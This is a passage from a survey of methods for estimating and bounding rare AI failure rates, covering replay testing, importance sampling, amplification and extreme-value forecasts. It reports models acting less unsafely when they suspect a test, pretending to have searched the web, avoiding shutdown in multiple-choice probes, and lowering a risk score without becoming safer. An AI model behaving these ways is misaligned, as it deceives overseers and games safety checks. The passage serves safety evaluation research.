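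The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. At 500 million answers a day, those rates work out to 8,500 and 176,000 cases a day. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

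Such an error affects the bound in the same way as w. If a failure never appeared in 3 million replayed conversations, but the replay understated its rate as badly as it did for calculator hacking, the bound would be 21 in a million instead of 1 in a million. Future errors could be larger, especially for failures too rare to have been checked against real traffic.

The replay also left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, API traffic and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. If the excluded traffic is 10 percent of all use, the replay alone can't support a bound on the overall failure rate below 10 percent.

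Replays are also too small to catch very rare failures, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. They searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misaligned behavior and found none. The rule of three would give a bound of about four in a million. They claimed a looser bound of 29 in a million because they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new behavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviors. At 500 million conversations a day, a behavior just below the looser bound would appear about 14,000 times a day.

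OpenAI now uses replays in its safety reports. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with the same model, the median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer failures. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its replay method.

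Outside researchers, who can't see private conversations, can replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, to estimate failure rates in real use. Their estimates for three recent models were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models tested, 95 percent of estimates were within a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely related to agents as for the others, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

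Agents are difficult to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool results. A model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time. A simulation that usually looks real may still leave out the rare event that causes a failure.

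Replays also look like ordinary use, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The evidence on how much recognition changes behavior is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing such suspicions had at most small effects on models' answers.

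### Changes after the test

A bound applies to the version tested, but developers keep changing their products. According to the GPT-5.6 card, its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. OpenAI published new safety results for GPT-5.6 in August 2026, about a month after its release.

By the formula for d, an update that changes the answer to one query in 100 could raise the failure rate by up to one percentage point, because every changed answer might be a failure. To keep a bound of one in a million without a new test, the developer would have to show that the update changes no more than about one answer in a million, and hardly any useful update would change so few.

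Behavior can also change when the model stays the same. Most products give the model a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's message. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that additions meant to improve a prompt could help one task and hurt another, for example by changing how reliably the model followed a required format. It recommends rerunning the tests before any prompt change reaches users, then releasing the change to 5 to 10 percent of traffic first. For a claimed failure rate of one in a million, rerunning the tests means another 3 million trials without a failure for each new prompt.

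New tools lead to kinds of queries that no earlier test could have included. If 1 percent of queries use a new payment tool, all of those queries could fail without contradicting the old test's results, for an overall failure rate of up to 1 percent. Replaying old conversations may not help, since people had no reason to ask for payments before the tool existed.

Users also change what they ask for. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test, in which a limited group uses the system before its full release, can make test queries more realistic but can't account for later changes. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from changes to the system prompt.

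Monitoring can reveal such changes, but often too late to protect the people already using the system. In *Available Guardrails*, a monitor that checked 2,000 cases detected a 2.5 percent change in outcomes only 11.3 percent of the time. A change that raises the failure rate from one in a billion to one in a million would be far harder to detect.

### Users who search for failures

Some users deliberately look for queries that cause failures and repeat the ones they find, so the values of w and d that the developer measured beforehand may not hold for them.

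If a trigger phrase spreads on social media, as in the earlier example, and 10,000 people try it in one afternoon, a service that had averaged one failure every two days could have 10,000 failures that afternoon. Nobody could have predicted this from the original failure rate, even if it had been measured perfectly.

The average rate also doesn't measure how hard a dangerous query is to find. If a system fails on one query in a million, someone sending random queries would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of a failure, while an attacker who learns from each refusal might need only 100.

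A developer needs to know how likely an attacker with a given amount of time, skill and computing power is to succeed at least once. Jones and colleagues instead study the highest failure probability among a set of sampled queries, which they call the worst-query risk. This is closer to what matters to an attacker than the average failure probability, but their method assumes that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

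OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 against attackers who can adjust their approach during a conversation, and reports how well it resists them in the worst case at different attack budgets. At a high budget, the model passes only if it resists every attack and the grader judges every attack correctly, so the scores vary more. OpenAI calls these results directional rather than definitive. It also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training for many different requests.

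A developer can still use the rule of three here by counting each complete attack as one trial, as in the red-teaming campaigns described earlier. After 299 failed attacks, the upper bound on the next attack's chance of success is 1 percent, but only if the attacker is no more capable than the testers. If 1,000 such attackers each had a 1 percent chance, about ten would succeed, and any successful attacker could publish the query for others to use.

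## Can importance sampling reduce the number of runs?

Testers who know roughly where a system fails can run more of their tests there. Those tests contain far more dangerous queries than ordinary use does. Importance sampling is the standard way to correct the results for this, and it can greatly reduce the number of runs. By the formula in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, ordinary sampling takes 10 billion runs to measure a failure rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 1 percent.

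### Weighting the failures

Suppose one query in 10,000 is about dangerous chemicals, the model fails on one in 1,000 of those, and it never fails on anything else. Its failure rate is then one in 10 million, and an ordinary test would need about 100 million queries to find ten failures.

The tester instead draws half of the test queries from the chemical ones and half from the rest. Each failure then gets a weight, which is the query's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability in the test. For a chemical query the weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and for an ordinary query it is 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 queries concern chemicals and about ten of them fail. The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of runs:

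(10 × 0.0002) / 20,000 = 10^-7.

This is the correct rate, and it comes from a test 5,000 times smaller. The estimate is right on average for any test distribution, as long as each query that can fail has some chance of being drawn.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single test. Suppose ordinary queries also fail, at a rate of one in a million, so that the true failure rate is 1.1 in a million. The 10,000 ordinary queries in the test have a 99 percent chance of showing no failures, and the tester then gets an estimate of about one in 10 million, 11 times too low. In the other 1 percent of tests, a single failure with a weight of 2 pushes the estimate to about one in 10,000, 91 times too high. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

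### The cross-entropy method

The ideal test distribution contains only queries that fail, in the same proportions as in the original distribution. If a query x has original probability P(x) and always fails, its probability in this test is P(x)/p, where p is the failure rate. Its weight is P(x) divided by P(x)/p, which is p. Every run is then a failure with weight p, so a single run gives the exact failure rate. But building this distribution requires already knowing p.

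The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal in rounds. The standard introduction is by de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*. In the simplest version, the tester repeats three steps:

1. Draw queries from the current test distribution, which at first is the original one, and find the failures.
2. Weight the failures and work out how common each feature, such as a topic or a number, is among them.
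3. Move the test distribution toward those proportions.

The third step reduces cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. The method depends on failures being concentrated in certain kinds of query. If every query has the same small chance of failing, the original distribution is already the best one, and choosing queries differently does not reduce the number of runs.

### Concentrated failures in arithmetic problems

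Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried the method on school arithmetic in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They wrote nine problem templates and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They then tested three small models, counting a failure when the majority vote over 4 to 24 answers to a problem was wrong.

The failures were highly concentrated. On a template about how many of a juggler's balls are blue, 82 percent of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems in which two sevenths of the balls of one type were blue, only one of 31 possible fractions. In one example, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about sweetened drinks, 86 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from problems with a ratio of some number of teaspoons of sugar to one cup of water. The model tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, which the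 problem did not call for.

In each round, Kim and colleagues moved the test distribution a tenth of the way toward the proportions seen among the failures. If two sevenths appears in 3 percent of the original problems and 82 percent of failures, ten rounds raise its share of the test to about 55 percent. As a safeguard, they drew a fixed share λ of the final test from the original distribution, trying values of 10, 30 and 50 percent.

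They then compared how many runs importance sampling and ordinary sampling needed for equally narrow 99 percent intervals. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvesting fruit, with a vote of 16 answers. On the same template, the reduction was only 2.8-fold with eight answers and 1.1-fold with four. Voting removes random slips and leaves systematic errors, which are easier for importance sampling to target. With λ at 10 percent and each model's largest vote, the median reduction across 17 combinations of model and template was 4.6-fold.

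A tester would probably save less in practice. These figures use the sample sizes that worked best, but a tester would have to choose a size in advance. They also count a vote of 16 answers as one run. Most users get a single answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well with single answers because the failures are less consistent.

The 156-fold saving was for a failure rate of about one in 1,000. For nine combinations of model and template, the researchers found no failures in 100,000 problems, so the cross-entropy method had no failures to work from. For those combinations, they could report only the ordinary exact interval for a million runs, which has an upper limit of 5.3 in a million at 99 percent confidence. Importance sampling therefore did not reduce the number of runs for the rarest failures, where testers most need it to.

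The weights also require the original probability of each query. Kim and colleagues knew these probabilities because they had written the templates. Nobody can write down the probability of every message people might send to a chatbot. A developer can estimate the shares of broad categories from real traffic, as in the chemical example. But if the estimated share is half the true one, the estimated failure rate for that category will also be half the true rate.

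### Sampling answers from an unsafe model

A tester can also keep the query fixed and make harmful answers more common. This helps because many queries fail only occasionally, as the earlier repeated-sampling experiment showed. Angell and colleagues wanted to measure each query's failure probability without sampling 10,000 answers every time.

They made an unsafe version of each model by steering it, which means changing its internal activations while it writes. They used the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model more likely to comply. The tester samples answers from the unsafe version and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Each probability is the product of the probabilities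 of the answer's tokens.

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10 under the unsafe model and one in 10,000 under the original. Its weight is 0.001. If it appears in 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe model, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. A tester who took 500 samples from the original model would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers.

Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but those answers are less like the original model's, and the weights become more uneven. Angell and colleagues reduced this mismatch by blending the token probabilities of the steered and original models and by switching to the original model after the first part of the answer. They chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point using a tenth of the queries and a cross-entropy criterion.

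The resulting estimates generally matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The researchers also measured flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless but leading questions. In those tests, the advantage over ordinary sampling was greater for flattery, the rarer behavior.

Some of the estimates were too low to check by brute force. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion. When another model reworded the question, the estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher, so one query's probability is a poor guide to the overall failure rate. Angell and colleagues excluded queries that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 brute-force samples from their accuracy comparison,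 so the comparison supports the method only for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. The estimate of 5 in a trillion could be accurate, or it could be too low because the unsafe model missed the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give.

### Amplifying a failure and extrapolating back

Reichherzer and colleagues developed ALE ("amplify, locate, estimate"), a method for failures that further training has made rare. Their main example is the model described earlier that they trained to compare secret tokens safely.

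The training changed the probability of each next token. ALE reverses that change and continues past the original model until the failure becomes common. On a scale where the retrained model is at −1 and the original is at 0, the amplified model at 4.5 failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12 percent.

The tester has to find a setting where failures are common but the failure rate has not started to level off. ALE does this by measuring how far the amplified model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. These measurements take extra runs (128 per setting in the main example), but nobody has to grade them.

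The tester then grades one batch of about 1,000 runs at the chosen setting. The batch gives a failure rate, and the token probabilities of the failing answers show how quickly that rate changes with amplification. ALE uses this slope to draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the retrained model. If the rate is 12 percent at 4.5 and falls by a factor of 5.5 with each step back, it is about one in 100,000 after 5.5 steps. A 10 percent error in the slope changes that estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

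Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates. The lowest rates were a little under one in 10,000 in the larger coding tasks and a few in 100,000 in the short ones. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases. However, all 41 comparisons used versions of one small model writing short pieces of code from fixed prompts. Each direct count also included at least five failures, so ALE's accuracy for failures too rare to count is unknown.

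### Failures that the new distribution misses

The tester can also reweight ALE's graded batch in the usual way, without assuming a straight line. Reichherzer and colleagues tried both methods on longer functions, which can fail in several ways. The table gives five of their 12 results. Coverage is the share of failures in the direct count whose code also appeared among the amplified model's failures. An estimate of 1 would match the direct count exactly.

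| Failure rate by direct count | Coverage | Extrapolated estimate, relative to direct count | Reweighted estimate, relative to direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 3.9 in 1,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 7.2 in 1,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting works well when the amplified model makes the same mistakes as the real one. In the first row, the amplified model makes different mistakes, and the reweighted estimate is 77 times too low. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.8 to 2 percent of the direct count. The interval doesn't reveal the error because the tester calculates it from the failures in the batch, which don't include the important ones. Extrapolation does better when coverage is poor, but its estimate in the third row is still eight times too low.

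Seeing many failures doesn't rule this out. In another experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues pushed the amplification three steps further than ALE recommends. The typical reweighted estimate was within a factor of 1.33 of the direct count, but one was 283 times too low. In a batch with less amplification, a single answer had supplied 99 percent of that estimate, and that answer never appeared in the more amplified batch.

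Other researchers have found the same problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the tester sees more failures. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and gives an estimate of zero. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) showed that general-purpose methods, including cross-entropy, can badly underestimate a failure rate while passing the standard diagnostic checks.

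### What a clean record proves

Certification requires an upper bound that holds even if the new distribution is a poor guess. The usual safeguard, which Kim and colleagues used, is to draw a share λ of the test queries from the original distribution. No query is then more than 1/λ times as common in the original distribution as in the test, so the earlier bound for a test that differs from real use, 3w/n, becomes 3/(λn).

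| Share of runs from the original distribution (λ) | 95% bound after 3 million clean runs | Clean runs for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary testing) | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 50% | 2 in a million | 6 million |
| 10% | 10 in a million | 30 million |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

Importance sampling therefore makes the bound worse when the test finds no failures. In the worst case, all the failures are in places that the targeted runs never reach, so only the λn ordinary runs count toward the bound. If λ is 10 percent, the other 90 percent of runs add nothing to it.

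The cross-entropy method avoids this penalty if it starts from the original distribution and never finds a failure. It then leaves the distribution unchanged, so the test is an ordinary one with a bound of 3/n. The penalty applies when the tester takes the targeted distribution from another source, such as the failures of an earlier model.

Blending two models token by token, as Angell and colleagues did, gives much weaker protection against large weights than drawing whole answers from the original model. If half of each token's probability comes from the original, each token can have a weight of up to 2, so a 100-token answer can have a weight of up to 2^100, far too large for a useful bound. Switching to the original model after ten tokens limits the weight to 2^10, or 1,024.

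Finding a failure improves the rate estimate for that kind of failure. Suppose a million runs with λ at 10 percent show that a known kind of failure occurs twice per million queries. Kinds of failure that never appeared in those runs could still have a combined rate of up to 30 per million. At 500 million queries a day, that is 1,000 failures of the known kind and up to 15,000 of unknown kinds each day.

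A clean record supports a tighter bound only if the tester can rule out failures outside the oversampled queries. If the tester in the chemical example knows that ordinary queries never fail, the largest possible weight of a failure is 0.0002, and the bound after n clean runs is 3 × 0.0002/n. Then 600 clean runs, half of them on chemical queries, give a bound of one in a million on the overall failure rate. Without that knowledge, the same 600 runs support a bound of only 1 percent.

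Arief and colleagues get their guarantee from a different assumption, orthogonal monotonicity, which means that once conditions are bad enough to cause a failure, making any of them worse never prevents it. This can be reasonable for a car following another too closely, where a higher speed or a shorter gap only makes a crash more likely. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), presents the assumption as a first step toward a theory of black-box systems. Prompts have no comparable order from safer to more dangerous, so the assumption does not apply to a chatbot.

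### A bound for weighted results

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, describes how to use importance sampling to certify systems such as drones and autonomous vessels. The tester first trains a statistical model to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, then draws some runs from the predicted failure conditions and the rest from normal operating conditions. From the weighted results, the tester calculates an upper bound on the failure rate.

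The formula comes from Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. If V is the sample variance of the weighted results and α the allowed chance of error, the upper bound is

estimate + √(2V × ln(2/α)/n) + 7 × ln(2/α)/(3λ(n − 1)).

This bound is valid for any number of runs, whereas the intervals Kim and colleagues used rely on an approximation that needs a reasonable number of failures. If the prediction of the danger zone is poor, the bound is looser but still valid, because the share λ from normal conditions limits the weights.

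With no failures, the estimate and the variance are both zero, so only the last term remains. At 95 percent confidence, that term is about 8.6/(λn), nearly three times the 3/(λn) above. Failures can only increase the other two terms, so certifying a failure rate of one in a million by this formula always takes more than 8.6 million runs, however well the tester predicts the danger zone, compared with 3 million for an ordinary test with no failures.

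The formula is more useful for measuring a fairly common failure precisely. Dietrich and colleagues simulated a drone that had to stay within a range of heights and failed to do so in about 1.37 percent of runs. With a million runs, 15 percent of them from the danger zone, and an allowed error of one in a million, their upper bound was 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent for ordinary sampling. They also report that the gap between their bound and the true rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary sampling. But when a test has no failures, the ordinary bound already shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so this advantage disappears for failures too rare to appear in the test.

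The certificate assumes that the tester knows the probabilities of starting conditions under both distributions, draws the runs independently and recognizes every failure. DNV adds that the simulator has to reflect the real system well enough and that the assumed operating conditions have to be appropriate. Engineers can often describe a drone's starting position and speed with a known distribution. For chatbot queries, a developer would have to use samples of real traffic and estimated category shares, which add errors that the formula does not cover.

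### Which methods are still black-box?

Methods that choose queries can treat the model as a black box, but those that change the model's answers need access to its internals or its token probabilities.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe version. The method periodically shifts effort toward partly written answers that look more likely to end in failure, but it uses the model's internal representations to identify them.

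*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, and generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach responses with a probability of one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used the method to study very long and repetitive answers, and it sometimes needed as few as 200 runs. Their tests of very long answers included the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

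This approach requires a failure that varies by degree, as answer length does, so that mild cases lead to severe ones. If a model behaves perfectly on every query except a hidden trigger, the method has no mild cases to follow. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, built from another model's representation of tokens. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

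| Method | What the tester changes | What the tester needs besides queries and graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Choice of queries | The original probability of each query |
| Dietrich and colleagues | Choice of starting conditions | The probability of each starting condition under both distributions |
| Eshra and colleagues | Choice of queries | A severity score and a second model to generate prompts |
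| Angell and colleagues | The model's answers | The model's weights |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | The model's answers | Token probabilities from before and after the training |
| Liu and colleagues | Effort spent on each partial answer | The model's internal representations |

The earlier proof covers every black-box test, so the first three methods still need at least about 3/p clean trials to certify a rate of p, unless the tester can rule out the flawed copy. Token probabilities can avoid this limit, because they let a tester calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. To bound the failure rate, though, the tester would have to account for all the harmful answers the model might give, including ones that neither the tester nor an unsafe version of the model has produced.

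## Can failure rates be forecast beyond the size of the test?

Token probabilities also let testers learn from queries that did not fail. Two queries may both get a refusal even though one has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a one in a trillion chance. A pass/fail record counts them the same. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead measured each query's probability of failure. They found that the highest probability in the test grows predictably as queries are added, so testers can use a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment.

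### From near misses to a forecast

The method first turns each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a more dangerous query. A probability of one in 100 million gives a score of −2.91, one in a million gives −2.63, and one half gives 0.37.

The forecast depends on how quickly high scores become rare. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, shows that the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel distribution. The share S of queries that score above a high level s then shrinks exponentially as s rises, so its logarithm is close to a straight line:

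ln S ≈ a × s + b, where a is negative.

They chose the Gumbel distribution by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous one resembles a longer search for the best result. They offer this as intuition, without proving it.

To make a forecast from m test queries, the tester takes four steps:

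1. Measure each query's failure probability and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of queries that score at least as high, from about 1/m for the highest to 10/m for the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. The forecast for the highest score is −(ln n + b)/a, which the tester converts back to a probability.

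### A worked example

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries and none produces a failure. The most dangerous query has a failure probability of one in a million, the tenth most dangerous has a probability of one in 100 million, and the eight between them lie on the same line. That line has a = −8.0 and b = −27.9, so the forecast score is (ln n − 27.9)/8.0.

| Number of queries | Highest score | Failure probability of the most dangerous query |
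|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.63 | one in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | one in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | one in 2,400 |
| 1 million | −1.76 | one in 340 |
| 500 million | −0.99 | one in 15 |

The tester can also forecast the overall failure rate by averaging the query-level probabilities along the line. In this example the rate is about 3 in 100 million, or 15 failures a day at 500 million queries a day. By comparison, 1,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound of 1.5 million failures a day.

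Almost all of this improvement depends on the assumption that the line continues. About 96 percent of the forecast failure rate comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000, and about half comes from queries rarer than one in 100,000. The forecast is also sensitive to the slope. Here, the exponent of the failure probability shrinks in size by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, from 10^-8 to 10^-6 to 10^-4.5. If it shrank by 20 percent at each step after the 1,000 measured queries, the forecast would be about 6 failures a day, and if it shrank by 30 percent, the forecast would be about 37.

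### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared each forecast with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

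Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The remaining 28 percent must therefore have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

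The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues treat underestimates as the more dangerous error because they give developers a false sense of security. A valid 95 percent upper bound would be too low at most 5 percent of the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. These deployments had up to 500,000 queries, but the researchers built them by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000.

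In most of these experiments, a failure meant producing one fixed sentence with the key information. A tester can calculate the probability of a given sentence from its tokens without sampling answers, but a model can produce the same information in many other words. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. In some cases no test query had a failure probability above one half, but a deployment query did. The forecasts correctly predicted this 75 percent of the time.

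Forecasts of misaligned choices were more accurate, with an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude, or about 15 percent. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the instructions it received beforehand. They caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

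The largest deployment with all-new queries had 90,000 queries, about as many as the service with 500 million queries a day receives in 16 seconds. Jones and colleagues reply that checking forecasts for billions of queries would be prohibitively expensive, and that reaching that scale takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to 90,000 covers about two powers of ten, compared with 5.7 for a day of this service's traffic and 8.3 for a year.

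Angell and colleagues addressed the fixed-sentence problem by using their importance sampling method to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They took 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, used 30 percent as an evaluation set to predict the highest probability among the other 70 percent, the deployment set, and found the predictions reliable. However, the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large. Because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request in the deployment set probably also appeared in the evaluation set in different words.

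### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on messages marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset. Their score was based on the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. They tried 11 open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and every model's forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, so forecasts from larger tests might be more accurate.

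They trace the errors to three causes. The ten highest scores vary by chance from one test to the next, which usually makes the forecast too high even if the true line is straight. The true line may also curve beyond the test, which makes the forecast too low if high scores become rare more slowly than a straight line predicts, and too high if they become rare more quickly. Finally, deployment may include a rare kind of query that the test happened to miss.

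Forecast errors can be largest when the test is missing a kind of query that occurs in deployment. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a trigger that always makes the model fail. There is a 99 percent chance that none of the 1,000 test queries in the worked example contains it. The forecast would then still be 15 failures a day, but the service would have about 5,000 more.

Forecasts can also be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat prompts to forecast the highest of 50,000 scores, and the forecast was too high on average for four of five kinds of score, including answer length and a toxicity rating. They think most of these overestimates probably occur because the scores approach a maximum, so the true values level off while the forecast line keeps rising. A tester who sees only the first 5,000 prompts may be unable to tell whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

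Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failure rate can be forecast more accurately. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. The most effective attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so most tests of 44 prompts contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less probable.

The method was harder to use on real toxic messages. The first attempts broke the models, and most of the replies checked consisted of asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the model still answered normally. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

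### Low probability estimation

Related research tries to estimate a rare failure's probability directly. Wu and Hilton (2024) named this problem low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The tester wants to know how often a model produces a precisely defined output on a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when that output is too rare to find by random sampling.

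Wu and Hilton used three very small language models that always chose the most likely next token. The inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code. For each distribution, they ran the model about 4.3 billion times to find tokens it produced at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion runs. They then gave each estimation method a budget equivalent to 65,536 runs.

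Two methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The better of these split each set of activations into two parts that were uncorrelated across inputs. It then combined every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, so 65,536 runs can approximate up to 4.3 billion.

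Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the extrapolation method that recombined activations. The other extrapolation method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the model's scores for the target token and the most likely token, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find a failing input, which is sometimes practically impossible. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a random-looking string. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a particular string, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Similarly, a model could have a failure that is hard to trigger deliberately but whose probability can be estimated from the model's internal structure.

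The experiments are still far from real use. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their inputs were independently chosen tokens and that each failure was a single token, which a developer could filter out. The failures that worry them involve long answers or a series of actions.

### How to score an estimate of a rare event

Researchers also have to decide which errors matter most. If the true probability is one in a billion, an estimate of one in a million is off by less than 0.0001 percentage points, but it is 1,000 times too high. Wu and Hilton therefore used a score that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

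p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the score penalizes underestimates more heavily. The score is infinite when the estimate is zero, which is common with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known true probabilities. A developer could not make this adjustment for a real failure, because the true probability would be unknown.

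*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduced a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. It also introduced an estimation method that moves toward the rare output in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. The method resembles Eshra and colleagues' but changes the model's internal activations instead of its prompts.

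On Wu and Hilton's test problems, the best method depended on how errors were scored. When errors in both directions counted about equally, the staged method scored better than the recombination method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method scored better because its estimates were usually too high. A safety tester may prefer overestimates, but a method that usually overestimates can still give an estimate that is too low. The staged method gave some estimates that were far too low, most visibly for random hexadecimal text, because it assumed the wrong shape for the tail of the activations.

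### Why a forecast is not a confidence bound

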